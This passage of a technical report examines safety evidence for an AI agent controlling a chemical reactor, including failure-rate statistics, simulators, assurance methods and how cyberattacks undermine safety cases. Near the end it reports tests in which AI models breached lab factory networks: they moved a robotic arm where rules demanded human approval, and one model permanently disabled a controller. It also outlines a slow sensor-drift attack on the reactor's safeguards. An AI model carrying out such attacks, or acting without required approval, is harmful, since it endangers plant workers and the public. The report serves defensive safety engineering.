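| Action filter and handover | Yes, on the same condition, but a falsified temperature can defeat it | The filter blocks some good commands and sometimes hands over unnecessarily |
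| Ordinary control as a fallback | Partly, since staff can disconnect a compromised agent and keep producing | The plant loses the AI's savings while the fallback runs |
| SIS | It limits the damage from an attack but needs security controls of its own | Each trip stops production |
| Relief valve | It has no software to attack, but does not control access | Its size may limit the feed rate |
| Human approval | Yes, if the approver uses a separate account and independent readings | Each decision takes time, and staff have less time for other work |

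The cost of a filter depends on how close to its limits the plant is most profitable. If the reactor is most efficient at 80 °C, a handover point of 84 °C costs almost nothing. If running at 86 °C would be more profitable, the owner loses that gain and will want to raise the handover point. Raising it to 86 °C would bring the worst-case peak to 92 °C. A fallback that restored cooling in two minutes instead of three would allow the higher handover point without a higher peak, so the money might be better spent on a faster cooling valve than on a better agent.

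Many of the answers in the security column depend on where the protections run. If the agent runs inside the field controller, as the newest Yokogawa release reportedly allows, putting the limits, the filter and the fallback there too would be convenient. However, a single fault or intruder could then disable all three, leaving only the SIS and the relief valve. Running the filter on a separate controller with its own temperature sensor adds equipment to maintain but removes this single point of failure.

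## The evidence that can support a safety claim about the AI

The filter, the trip and the relief valve limit the harm from the agent's errors, but the reactor's safety case also needs a figure for how often those errors occur. The limit is two dangerous errors a year if the safety case takes credit for the operator's response, and one every five years if it doesn't. The most direct evidence that the agent meets such a limit is a record of operation without dangerous errors, and a short calculation gives the lowest error rate that a clean record can support.

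### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the agent makes dangerous errors at random, at a constant average rate of λ an hour. The chance that it runs for T hours without one is

P(no failures in T hours) = e^(−λT)

The chance of a clean record over T hours is 5% when λT equals the natural logarithm of 20, or about 3, where λ is the failure rate. If the true rate were above 3/T, the chance would be less than 5%, so statisticians call 3/T the 95% upper limit on the failure rate.

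Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* assumes that each input has a fixed chance p of making the software fail. With K inputs an hour, the chance of running for t hours without failure is (1 − p)^(Kt), which is very close to e^(−Kpt) when p is small. This formula suits a controller that acts at regular intervals. The reactor's agent acts 60 times an hour, so one dangerous error a year means one bad decision in about 525,600.

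The first trial at ENEOS Materials lasted 840 hours. If it was free of dangerous failures, it supports only a claim that the failure rate is below 3/840, or about 3.6 × 10⁻³ an hour. The trial therefore can't rule out an AI that makes a dangerous error about every 12 days, although a far better AI would have produced the same record. Control Global reports no manual takeover and no product outside specification, but these results don't directly count dangerous failures and could miss a dangerous command that the AI's rule-based limits blocked.

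| Claim about the AI | Clean running needed |
|---|---|
| At most one dangerous failure in 280 hours | 840 hours (35 days) |
| At most two a year, the reactor's limit with credit for the operator | 1.5 years |
| At most one a year | 3 years |
| At most one in five years, the reactor's limit without that credit | 15 years |
| At most 10⁻⁵ an hour, the lowest rate engineers may normally claim for ordinary control | 300,000 hours (34 years) |

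By 2026 the ENEOS column had run under AI control for more than four years, or about 35,000 hours. If one model had run throughout without a dangerous failure, the upper limit on its dangerous failure rate would be about 8.6 × 10⁻⁵ an hour, or one failure every 16 months. That would be respectable evidence, but well short of the last row of the table.

*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) considers how long a system with a clean record will keep working. For an observer with no earlier opinion about the failure rate, the chance of t more hours without failure after T clean hours is T/(T + t). The chance of doubling the record is therefore one half, however long the record is. After 840 clean hours, the chance of getting through the next year without failure is 840/9,600, or about 9%. This calculation is Bayesian, which means it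 treats probability as a degree of belief, but for the same observer the 95% limit on the failure rate is again 3/T.

### What the calculation assumes

The hours in the record have to be a fair sample of the hours to come. Suppose the river is unusually warm for 2% of the year. A year at the reactor without a failure then includes only about 175 hours with warm water, so the upper limit on the failure rate in those conditions is 3/175, or one failure in 58 hours. An agent could have an excellent average and still be likely to fail in the hottest week of the summer. Littlewood and Strigini point out more generally that software's reliability can only be stated for a particular environment, and that engineers have no good way to convert the figure for one environment into a figure for another.

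The model also has to stay the same. If a new version took over at ENEOS in April 2022, as Yokogawa reports, none of the 840 hours counts towards the new version's record.

### Ways to need fewer hours

A supplier could fairly object that nobody installs an agent knowing nothing about it. The Bayesian method allows for such prior knowledge. An engineer states an opinion about the failure rate before the test, then updates it with the results. The simplest kind of prior opinion is equivalent to adding imaginary hours of failure-free operation to the real ones. To claim a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ an hour after one real year without failure, the engineer would need a prior opinion worth about 33 years of failure-free operation. Littlewood and Strigini give a more extreme case, in which an engineer who wants to claim a median life of a million hours after testing for 1,000 must already believe in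 almost that figure before the test starts.

A good development method might justify some of that belief. If a method has succeeded in all of n earlier projects, and the engineer began with no opinion about it, the chance that the next project succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, the chance that the eleventh agent falls short is still 1 in 12. This estimate also assumes that the eleventh project resembles the others, but a butadiene column and an exothermic reactor have little in common, even if the supplier is the same.

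Running many identical units also saves time. Butler and Finelli consider a flight computer whose chance of failure in a ten-hour flight must be no more than 10⁻⁹. Seeing one failure would take an average of more than a million years with one computer and 114 years with 10,000. Rates like the reactor's are much easier to test, since 34 identical agents could collect 300,000 hours of operation in a year. But agents trained on simulators of different plants aren't identical, even if they use the same algorithm. And if all 34 plants have a mild summer, their combined record provides very little evidence about how the agents would perform in a hot one.

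Butler and Finelli's pessimism is sometimes applied to failure rates that their argument doesn't cover. Their argument is about rates below 10⁻⁷ an hour, and the strictest target in the table, 10⁻⁵ an hour, is 100 times that. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that where they can, only following a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, part 3 of IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing, most strongly at SIL 4, but part 7 acknowledges that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

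The most useful response for the reactor is to require less reliability from the agent. If the safety case credits the operator, the trip and the relief valve, the agent needs to run without failure for a year and a half instead of 34 years. Littlewood and Strigini recommend designing plants so that nobody has to rely on ultra-reliable software. They cite guidelines for Britain's nuclear industry under which engineers could never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands.

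Some designs also make the risk easier to calculate. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* covers a method that pairs a complex channel with one so simple that it may be perfect, meaning that no design fault can make it fail. The chance that both fail is at most the complex channel's chance of failing multiplied by the chance that the simple one isn't perfect. If the reactor's agent makes one dangerous error a year, and engineers allow a 5% chance that the filter's design is flawed, on average no more than 0.05 errors a year get past it. Failures caused by broken sensors and sticking valves need a separate estimate. The 5% is a judgement, and it also has to cover the chance that the heating rate was estimated wrongly.

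### Simulated hours

A simulator can produce test hours much faster than a plant can. The reactor's agent acts once a minute, so a simulator that takes a tenth of a second per action runs 600 times faster than the plant and simulates 300,000 hours in three weeks. Butler and Finelli note that slow systems are the ones where such acceleration can work, although someone also has to check whether each action was right.

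The value of simulated hours as evidence depends on the simulator. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) requires the simulator to reproduce the real dynamics, cover the operating environment and give the agent the kind of inputs it will receive once installed. A simulator of the reactor would fail the first requirement if it assumed a constant heating rate, the second if its cooling water never got warm, and the third if its temperature readings always arrived on time and without error. For the hours to count towards the bound, the simulator also has to present each condition about as often as it will occur in the plant.

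Engineers can check a simulator by giving it the plant's recorded inputs and comparing its predictions with what happened, preferably with records that weren't used to build it. Such records are plentiful around 80 °C but scarce above 90 °C, because operators try to keep the reactor below that temperature. The *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (2021), from Japan's Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes, assume a simulator for reinforcement learning partly because plants rarely supply measurements near the upper limits of their equipment. They also say that developers should "fully" verify the simulator's validity, which is hard near those limits because of the same shortage of data.

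Doubt about the simulator soon outweighs anything that more simulated hours can add. Suppose 300,000 clean simulated hours support a rate of 0.09 dangerous errors a year. An engineer is 95% confident in the simulator, but thinks that if it is wrong, the agent might err once a month. The expected rate is then

0.95 × 0.09 + 0.05 × 12 ≈ 0.69 errors a year

Nearly all of this comes from the 5% doubt, so running the simulator for another three weeks would barely change the result, but a better check of the simulator could change it more. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) formally treats this kind of problem, where an expert has only partial confidence in a claim and wants to avoid overstating it.

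### Experiments on simulators

Vyas and Mercangöz's 2026 experiment with language-model agents on a simulated chemical plant shows how little a modest number of runs can establish. Without an agent, 18 of 20 fault scenarios ended in a plant stop, and three of the four models cut this to between five and eight when something checked their actions. That improvement is too large to attribute to chance, but chance could explain the differences between the three models. If the scenarios were a random sample, five stops in 20 would be compatible with a true rate of about 9% to 49%, and eight stops with a rate of 19% to 64%. Even an agent with no stops would have shown only that its rate was below about 14%.

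Every scenario began with a fault, so to estimate dangerous errors per year, an owner would also need to know how often each fault happens and how the agent behaves during the many hours when nothing is wrong.

Imrie and colleagues use a simulated wheeled vehicle as their example. It has to reach its goal in at least 60% of missions before its energy runs out, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and keep the chance of hitting an obstacle to about 10%. Running 29 missions in a row without a collision would be enough to support the last requirement at 95% confidence. The reactor's agent may make only one dangerous decision in about 260,000, so the same kind of test would need nearly 800,000 decisions in a row without a dangerous one. The example is useful for showing how to set out the argument, but it gives little idea of how much evidence a plant needs.

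### Japan's guidelines for AI in plants

The Japanese guidelines, issued by the economy ministry (METI), the health ministry and the fire agency, are specifically for chemical and oil plants. The owner states what the whole system should achieve, then states what the AI component must deliver, and then checks the data, model, software and maintenance arrangements. The component gets one of four safety levels: 0, 0.1, 0.2 or 1. The level depends on how much harm a wrong output could do and how much a person could do about it, and it determines how strict the checks are.

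A wrong output at the reactor could kill someone, so the guidelines' simple table doesn't apply and the owner has to do a full SIL assessment. The guidelines forbid giving an AI component a safety function at SIL 2 or above. If the independent trip performs the whole safety function, the agent has no SIL and its level is 0.2. This level isn't a failure rate, and two agents could pass the checks for it even if one erred ten times as often as the other.

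Removing the operator can change the result of the assessment. Where the worst outcome is a very slight injury that people can't easily avoid, an AI that only gives advice is at level 0.1, but one that acts directly needs the full SIL assessment. *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021), from the Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes, includes the Yokkaichi column as a case in which an operator judges each of the AI's outputs before using it. The AI took direct control the following January, so the published assessment describes a less demanding arrangement than the one used since.

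The example isn't independent, either. Yokogawa says the manager who proposed the project and a general manager at the plant's owner had served together on the committee that wrote the guidelines for METI. Their experience probably made the guidelines more practical, but an outsider might have asked harder questions about the column.

### Training data and past records

An analysis of the training data can support a claim about what the agent has encountered, for example that it trained with cooling water of up to 32 °C. According to the guidelines, a good data set has coverage, meaning enough examples of every situation, including the rare and risky ones, and uniformity, meaning that each situation appears as often as it does in real life. These two goals conflict. If the reactor's cooling water is warm for 2% of the year, warm water should make up 2% of a uniform data set, but a developer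 worried about summer would want much more. It makes sense to train the agent with extra warm-water data and estimate its error rate from a test with the true proportion.

Good coverage doesn't show that the agent learned the right response. In reinforcement learning, the agent also partly creates its own data, because the states it visits depend on the actions it tries. Imrie and colleagues therefore replace the fixed data sets of ordinary machine learning with a training plan, a test plan for the developers and a verification plan that an independent team writes. At the reactor, the developer should be able to show how many simulated hours the agent spent with warm water and high feed at the same time, not just the total for each condition.

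Records from the real plant have a different weakness, which is that they can't test valve moves the operators didn't make. The developers of the Yokkaichi AI trained it on a simulator and listed a year of actual plant data as their test data. Such records show what the column did after an operator moved the valves, but not what would have happened if the AI had moved them differently.

### Proof

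A mathematical proof can cover every input in a range, including inputs that were never tested. At the reactor, engineers might prove that for any temperature reading from 70 °C to 84 °C and any permitted feed, the agent's requested cooling flow stays at or above a certain minimum. Such a proof is realistic for a small neural network with a few numerical inputs. It is much harder for a language model that also reads maintenance notes, so engineers may prefer to prove the property for the limiter outside the agent.

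Littlewood and Strigini see two problems with proofs. The first is that a proof may contain a mistake. They expected better techniques to greatly reduce this problem, and proof-checking software has since done so. Their more basic objection is that a proof applies to a description of the product and its surroundings, which may not match reality. For example, a proof may show that the agent always requests 50 litres of cooling water a minute, a rate calculated for water at 25 °C. If the water is warmer in July, the reactor overheats even though the proof is correct.

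Other engineers allow for such mismatches by adding a margin. Littlewood and Strigini doubt that this works for software, because nobody can say what it would mean to make a program 20% stronger. But much of the uncertainty about the reactor is physical. Engineers can require 20% more cooling than calculated, and that margin protects against warm water regardless of which software sets the flow.

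### Tests on real equipment

Before the agent controls the vessel, engineers can run it on the actual field controller with a simulator in place of the plant. This tests what a pure simulation leaves out, such as whether setpoints arrive on time, what the control loops do when the agent crashes and whether the handover works. It can support the claim that the fallback controller takes over within the time the filter allows. The chemistry is still simulated, so the test can't show that the cooling is sufficient.

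The next step at ENEOS Materials was a six-month period in which the AI proposed valve settings and operators entered the ones they accepted. At one proposal every 15 minutes, that comes to about 17,500 proposals. This stage shows whether the proposals look sensible to people who know the column. It isn't equivalent to six months of autonomous operation, because the rejected settings were never tried on the column. The number of rejections, and the reasons for them, would be the most valuable result of those months, but Control Global doesn't report them.

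The Japanese guidelines require tests before a plant begins operating with a reinforcement learning system. They rule out deploying the system early and letting it improve in use, as some developers would prefer. A first trial on the real reactor could start with narrow limits on both flows, in cool weather and with an extra operator on shift. Its results would apply only to those conditions.

### York's methods for organising the evidence

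Researchers at the University of York have published two methods for turning this evidence into a safety case. One of them, *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), covers only the learned component. Its six stages address the component's role, its safety requirements, the data, the training, the verification and the installation. Each stage ends with an argument template that the developer fills in with the evidence just collected. According to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for an AI that detects pedestrians for a car's emergency brake, the process produces 34 items of evidence.

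AMLAS takes the component's safety requirements as given. If someone wrongly decides that the reactor's agent may make ten dangerous errors a year, the developer can follow every stage correctly and still produce a sound argument for the wrong target. The guidance states this assumption, which the safety case for the whole system must justify.

SACE, an eight-phase process described by McDermid and colleagues, covers that wider case for autonomous systems in complex environments. Developers first define where the system will operate and which situations could be hazardous there. They then set out how the system will stay safe, turn this into requirements and a design, and analyse what happens when parts fail. A separate phase covers operation outside the intended conditions, because no autonomous system can be expected to stay within them forever. For the reactor, developers would have to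 specify in this phase what the agent does when the river is warmer than anyone planned for. In the eighth phase, they check the result by testing and simulation, using AMLAS to supply the argument for the learned parts.

AMLAS was written mainly for supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples and engineers can mark each answer right or wrong. A controller's actions are harder to judge individually, because whether it is right to cut the reactor's cooling may depend on what the agent does with the feed ten minutes later. Imrie and colleagues, also at York, therefore adapt AMLAS to reinforcement learning by stating requirements for whole sequences of actions, such as a complete mission. For the reactor, a sequence might be one increase in production from start to finish.

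These methods make it harder to overlook a kind of evidence, but they don't determine how much is enough. If an owner filled in every pattern with 840 hours of operation as the main support, a reviewer would still need the 3/T calculation to see how weak that support was.

### Monitoring after installation

Monitoring can support the claim that the assumptions behind the other evidence still hold. One of the Japanese examples, a refinery AI from the oil company ENEOS and the software company Preferred Networks, has to report when the plant enters a state outside its training. The developers also set a limit on how often it may wrongly report that a state is familiar. Without this limit, a system that never raised a warning would appear to be operating only in familiar states.

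Dangerous errors are too rare to monitor directly. Six months without one at the reactor supports only an upper limit of six a year, three times what the owner can accept with credit for the operator. Handovers to the fallback controller are more common, so they give earlier information. If the filter normally takes over once a month, the chance of four or more handovers in a month is about 2%. After a month like that, the owner would have good reason to look for scale on the pipes, a new feed or a fault in the agent.

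Monitoring fails if the error gives no early sign. A sensor stuck at 80 °C produces no handovers, so the monthly report would look unusually good. Monitoring also comes after the decision to put people near the plant, so it can't justify that decision on the first day.

### When the model changes

When a supplier retrains the agent, the count of hours without a failure strictly speaking returns to zero. The new version may well be better, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no upper limit on the damage a bad repair can do. They see no way to gain high confidence in a repair from the operating record alone except by running the system for a long time afterwards.

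Frequent updates can therefore make a sufficient record impossible. If a supplier replaces the reactor's agent every six months, no version runs for more than half a year, and the lowest limit its own record can support is six errors a year. To support a limit of two a year, the owner needs to run each version for a year and a half. An owner who wants to use operating history as evidence has to accept fewer improvements to the agent.

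Fixing faults also tends to improve reliability less as testing continues. Littlewood and Strigini show test results from a command and control system whose developers tried to fix each fault as it appeared. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total running time grew almost twelvefold, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and the remaining ones can cause failures extremely rarely. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

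Keeping the old model doesn't always preserve the evidence. The Japanese guidelines call for owners to update the model when equipment or operating procedures change, because such changes affect its output. But Yokogawa counts it as a strength that the ENEOS model could stay in use after modifications to the plant. In both cases, part of the record no longer applies, because either the model or the plant has changed. The staff at Yokkaichi said they could go right back to the current model if the next one didn't work. That precaution is sensible as long as the column hasn't been altered in the meantime.

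Some evidence remains valid after an update, including the trip tests, the proof for an external limiter and the checks on the simulator. The owner can also run the new version through every scenario used for the old one and examine each decision that differs. If the two versions differ in only 50 of a million simulated decisions, engineers can examine all 50. Identical decisions on old scenarios are reassuring, but they don't show how the new version will behave in a situation that neither version has encountered.

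### What security evidence leaves unproved

Suppliers often have a thick file of security evidence to offer as well, and some of it looks like evidence of reliability.

| Evidence | What it can support at the reactor | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Security certificate | A particular product version, or the supplier's way of developing it, met stated security requirements when an assessor checked | Whether the agent chooses enough cooling |
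| Penetration test | A particular team, with the time and access it had, could not reach the SIS | What a better team would find, and what the agent does when nobody interferes |
| Patch record | Staff fixed known vulnerabilities promptly | Unknown vulnerabilities, and whether the patched system controls the reactor as well as before |

The 3/T formula doesn't apply to a penetration test. Two weeks without a break-in don't give an upper limit on successful attacks per year, because attackers don't arrive at random and may use a method that the testers never tried. A long period without changes strengthens the statistical case for an agent's reliability, but it may also mean that staff have left vulnerabilities unpatched.

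An agent could have all three items in perfect order and still overheat the reactor every August. Security records still give the safety argument some support. Signed model files and protected logs can show which version of the agent ran, for how many hours and on what readings. Without them, the owner would have trouble defending the value of T.

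## How cyberattack undermines a safety case, and how the two are combined

Signed model files and protected logs help the owner defend a count of operating hours, but the rest of the safety case also depends on security, because the heat calculations, trip tests and drills are all based on the assumption that nobody is trying to damage the plant.

A safety case depends on assumptions as well as evidence, and an attacker who gets into the plant's computers may be able to make several of those assumptions false at once. Even a safety case that deals correctly with every accident can therefore fail to show that the plant is safe.

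### The Triton attack

In 2017 attackers broke into a refinery and petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and reached the workstation that engineers used to program its SIS. From there they installed malware, which investigators named Triton, on the plant's Schneider Electric Triconex safety controllers. FireEye, a security company that investigated the attack, published its account in December 2017.

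A Triconex controller runs the same program on three processors and compares them, so that a fault in one processor doesn't prevent an emergency shutdown. According to FireEye, a check between the processors failed while the attackers were trying to reprogram the controllers. The controllers then went to their safe state and shut the process down. FireEye concluded that the attackers probably hadn't meant to cause the shutdown, since they could have stopped the plant much more simply. A US indictment unsealed in 2022, against an employee of a Russian government research institute, alleges that the malware caused two emergency shutdowns and that its purpose was to let the plant run unsafely while appearing normal. People who responded to the attack later said that staff had blamed the first shutdown on an equipment fault.

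The attack falsified the assumption that the SIS is independent of whatever causes an accident. The safety controllers were separate devices with their own logic, but an intruder could reach them over the network. A physical key switch on each controller should have prevented reprogramming, but staff had left the keys in the position that allows it. Having three processors didn't help either, because all three run whatever program someone loads. Even a perfect record of trip tests from before the break-in would have been no evidence that the trip still worked afterwards.

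The plant shut down safely, so a design feature intended for random faults protected people from an attack. But a more carefully written program might have passed the check.

### What an attacker could falsify at the reactor

The original safety argument for the example reactor rested on four claims: the heating rate is limited (G1), the operator responds promptly (G2), the trip is effective (G3) and the remaining risk is tolerable (G4). The filter and fallback controller that engineers added later have their own assumptions.

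| Assumption | How an attacker could make it false | Effect on the argument | What would support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The temperature reading is true | Shift or freeze the reading that the agent, filter and alarm share | G2 fails because the alarm comes late or never; G3 survives if the SIS has its own sensor | Regular comparison with the SIS sensor and with the heat that the cooling water carries away |
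| Nobody has altered the agent's objective | Replace the model or change its production target | G1 may still hold, but G4 underestimates how often the agent errs | Signed model files, and setpoint limits outside the agent's zone |
| The SIS is independent | Reach it through a workstation or a data link | G3 fails and only the relief valve is left | A locked key switch, no inbound connection, and checks of the running program against an approved copy |
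| The fallback works | Disable the fallback controller or lock the operator out | The filter has nothing to hand over to, and G2 fails | A separate controller, and drills with the network disconnected |
| Cooling water keeps flowing | Stop the pumps from another part of the site | G2 and G3 both weaken | Local control of the pumps and a second supply |

Stuxnet, malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges while showing operators normal readings, is a well-known precedent for the first row. CSET's *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning* warns that a model trained on a network's own data could generate fake readings that make a control system damage its plant, and that attackers could also create false alarms until operators stopped taking real ones seriously.

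A sudden false reading might attract attention, so a patient attacker would change it slowly. Suppose the error in the shared temperature reading grows by 0.1 °C a day. The agent keeps the displayed temperature at 80 °C, and after 100 days the reactor is really at 90 °C. Every setpoint has stayed within its permitted range, and each day's change was too small to stand out from ordinary fluctuations. If the agent now gets both settings wrong, the filter hands over to the fallback at a displayed 84 °C, which is really 94 °C. The fallback needs three minutes, so the reactor reaches the trip point just as cooling returns. The alarm is set at a displayed 90 °C, so it sounds at the same moment as the trip.

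A daily comparison with the SIS's own sensor would expose this attack. If the owner investigated any disagreement of more than 2 °C, staff would find the attack after about three weeks, with the reactor at 82 °C. The comparison is an ordinary engineering check, but it would help here only if it ran somewhere the attacker could not reach.

Other slow attacks work without falsifying any readings. Koelemij lists delayed maintenance, altered alarm priorities and eroded operating margins among the changes that can each look plausible but together bring a plant closer to an accident. At the reactor, an attacker who had changed the agent's objective might run the feed at its cap, hold the temperature at 83 °C and keep recommending that staff postpone cleaning the cooling pipes. Each of these is within its own limit, but the calculation behind G3, which predicts how hot the reactor gets after a trip,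 assumed clean pipes and a normal feed. Engineers could repeat that calculation every week with the plant's current values and investigate if the margin shrinks, even if no limit has been crossed.

### AI models as attackers

How easily an attacker could do this depends partly on skill, and in 2026 several security companies tested how much of that skill an AI model can supply. Booz Allen, an American technology and defence contractor, built an isolated imitation of a factory in its laboratory in Virginia. It contained hundreds of devices, including real controllers, a motor drive and a robotic arm, arranged in layered zones like those of a working plant. Pogorelec reports in *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) that the company told the models where the network's subnets began and ended, but gave them no engineering documents or guidance on control systems. The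 models achieved all eight of the company's goals. In the last test they found the robotic arm, took control of it and moved it. The rules required them to wait for a person's approval before any physical action.

In one run, a model went from the outer boundary to an action inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. In another test, a model found a single gateway with open, authenticated sessions to 14 devices, including every programmable controller it had identified. It determined that it could command the controllers and falsify the operators' screens at the same time. A hazard study might well treat those controllers and screens as separate safeguards without mentioning the gateway that connects them.

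The models mostly used default passwords and the devices' own protocols, as a skilled engineer could have done, so a plant that had changed its passwords would have been harder to attack. Firewalls and segmentation slowed the models or flagged unusual activity, though the models often found another route. In one run, a local setting on one device blocked a remote motor start, which suggests that simple physical protections, such as the key switch neglected in the Triton case, still matter. "Eight out of eight" is the number of goals reached, not the success rate of attempts. Booz Allen also stands to gain from alarming results, since its *OT Cybersecurity for Business* advertises more than 500 security assessments and its press release about the study promotes a product for countering AI attackers.

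In September 2026 the security company Forescout published a narrower test on a harder target. Its researchers already knew how to run their own code on one programmable controller made by WAGO. They asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to adapt the method to a similar controller without access to the source code. Claude succeeded, but only after the researchers repeatedly steered it out of dead ends. The final stage took 8 hours and 32 minutes of session time over several days and cost $535.74. Once the method worked, Claude produced two working variants in 12 minutes. The researchers then asked it to extend the attack, and it permanently disabled the controller.

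Forescout acknowledges that the same researcher might have done the job faster and more cheaply without AI, while keeping the controller working. But the researchers did not use the frontier models they describe as already finding vulnerabilities at scale, so the test may understate what a well-equipped attacker could do. Forescout also has a commercial interest in the results, which it uses to promote its framework for automated defence.

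Real attackers had just targeted programmable controllers of this general type at American water utilities. Cybersecurity Dive reports 12 affected states, while Pogorelec's later article reports at least seven. The attackers changed passwords and left operators temporarily unable to monitor their systems. Some utilities had to suspend water service briefly or deal with sewage floods. According to Forescout, the attackers didn't need sophisticated methods because the controllers were exposed to the internet. The costly technique in Forescout's own test is therefore a poor guide to how soon someone will attack a badly protected plant.

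A third company, Frenos, tested only planning. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*, reports that ten unnamed models made 2,520 attempts to write complete attack plans against industrial systems. Three models succeeded in about 90% of attempts. Three others that Frenos considered frontier models succeeded in only 18% to 32%, and the best foreign open-weight model, which anyone can download, succeeded in 36%. A plan can still fail on real equipment, and nobody else can check the results without the models' names. But Frenos used a fairly simple setup, and its chief technology officer thinks a better one would have improved the scores.

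These tests show that some older assumptions about attackers need re-examining, though no test showed an AI model causing a dangerous process upset in a chemical plant with an isolated SIS.

### Assumptions with an expiry date

For decades, owners protected control systems mainly by isolating them, according to Booz Allen's *Critical Infrastructure Under Attack*. The systems' obscurity also helped protect them. *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026) reports that the expertise and effort needed to attack such systems often discouraged hackers, and that AI is now lowering this barrier. By August 2026, American agencies were warning about attacks on Siemens controllers, and *Hackers Using AI to Target Siemens PLCs in Critical US Sectors* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the hackers used AI.

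Security level 2 (SL 2) in IEC 62443 assumes an attacker with only general skills. If such an attacker can get knowledge of control systems from an AI model, more people can mount the attacks that SL 3 is meant to resist, even though the plant's equipment hasn't changed. An owner who chose SL 2 years ago because few outsiders understood the controllers should reconsider that choice.

Assumptions about how long an attack takes can also become outdated. An intruder who worked as fast as Booz Allen's 16-minute run and then set both of the reactor's flows wrongly would cause a trip 26 minutes after breaking in, too soon for weekly log reviews to help. The safety case should therefore date each assumption about attackers and list the events that would require reviewing it, such as a newly published vulnerability or a test in which a model does something that previously took a team of specialists.

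Some equipment will fail such a review, and the owner won't be able to fix it. *New report urges stronger OT security* (The IT Nerd, 2026) describes an industry coalition's call to protect old and unpatchable devices. At the reactor, the owner would have to put such a device behind a better-protected boundary or stop relying on it for safety.

### Bringing attackers into the safety analysis

*Security-Informed Safety* (2013), by Robin Bloomfield, Kateryna Netkachova and Robert Stroud, proposes a way to include attackers in a safety case. The analyst starts from a structured safety case and examines how security could affect each part of it, including the supply chain, user behaviour, and controls that weaken as attackers improve. This method is more careful than the paper's subtitle, "If It's Not Secure, It's Not Safe", which overstates the point because data theft alone doesn't make a plant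 less safe.

The method would add "even if someone has taken over the agent's server" to the reactor's claim G3 itself. The trip tests and the peak-temperature calculation still support the new claim, but it needs three further claims: that nobody can reprogram the SIS without a physical key, that staff would notice a changed program before the next start-up, and that the cooling-water pumps don't depend on the agent's network.

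STPA-Sec considers attackers earlier, during hazard analysis. In *An Integrated Approach to Safety and Security Based on Systems Theory* (2014), William Young and Nancy Leveson describe the method and argue that security staff should start with the losses they must prevent, because the list of possible attackers and methods is endless. The steps are the same as in ordinary STPA, but the causal scenarios include deliberate acts. For the unsafe action "the SIS does not stop the feed above 100 °C", a team would list both accidental causes (a stuck valve, a failed sensor) and deliberate ones (a replaced program, a falsified reading). One safeguard, such as a temperature switch with no network connection, can address both kinds of cause.

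The method is less useful for working out how an attacker would get in. Christoph Schmittner and colleagues applied it to a hybrid vehicle's battery management system in *Limitation and Improvement of STPA-Sec for Safety and Security Co-analysis* (2016), found several limitations in how it handled security, and proposed changes. The reactor's owner would still need a security specialist to trace the routes into the SIS.

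An owner who already has a HAZOP can use Marszal's method to review it for security instead of starting again. In the row for too little cooling, an intruder could cause the deviation through the agent, silence the alarm and perhaps disable the trip, so the row needs a safeguard that nobody can reach over a network. In the row for reverse feed flow, the recommended non-return valve is already such a safeguard because it is purely mechanical. Reviewing the HAZOP takes less work than starting again because the team has already worked out the causes and consequences, but the review inherits any gaps. If the original team had no row for high feed and low cooling together, nothing in the HAZOP would prompt the security reviewers to consider that combination, which is the most dangerous pair of settings an attacker could send.

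### One case or two

IEC TR 63069, the technical report on using the safety and security standards together, separates safety work from security work. Security staff protect the safety functions, and each side checks that its measures don't undermine the other's. Safety engineers may then assume that the security measures are effective when they evaluate the safety functions.

This division lets each group work on problems it understands, but the safety case then depends heavily on the assumption that security measures are effective. At the Saudi plant, an analysis that assumed attackers couldn't reach the trip system would have remained correct on paper after they did. Effectiveness is also a matter of degree. A firewall may stop most intruders, and the safety engineer needs to know what happens when one gets through.

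The alternative is a single case that covers accidents and attacks. Its main attractions are that everyone can see a shared weakness, such as the gateway in Booz Allen's laboratory, and one person has to resolve disagreements. Koelemij would keep the professions separate but wants an organisation with shared risk criteria and the authority to settle conflicts between security, control objectives and process safety. Without these, Koelemij argues, each discipline may improve its own part of the system and miss how a failure spreads through the whole.

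Putting safety and security in a single case has practical drawbacks. Operators, contractors and regulators should be able to read the safety argument, but an owner would be unwise to show all of them a list of ways into the SIS. Security also changes faster than safety, since a new vulnerability can appear at any time while the reactor's chemistry may stay the same for years. With a single case, an update to a remote-access program could mean reapproving the heat calculations. Nikita Johnson and Tim Kelly, in *Devil's in the Detail* (2019), propose a framework in which safety and security teams keep separate arguments and exchange information at agreed points.

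Much of the dispute is about whether people will keep the links between the two cases up to date. Linked cases work if each security condition in the safety case has an owner, current evidence and a stated consequence when it fails. They work badly if the safety team writes "security will protect the SIS" and the security team never learns that the safety case relies on the key switch. For the reactor, linked cases are probably better if one manager owns the links. The link for the key switch might require that the switch stays locked except during approved maintenance, that the shift supervisor checks it every day, and that the agent hands over to the fallback if anyone finds it unlocked without a permit.

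### Patching, lockouts and isolation

A good link between safety and security must also cover cases where a sensible security measure makes the plant less safe. Suppose the SIS supplier releases a security patch. Security staff want to install it within days, because attackers can use the published patch to find the flaw. Safety engineers want to test the trip first, because the patch changes the software that their evidence covers.

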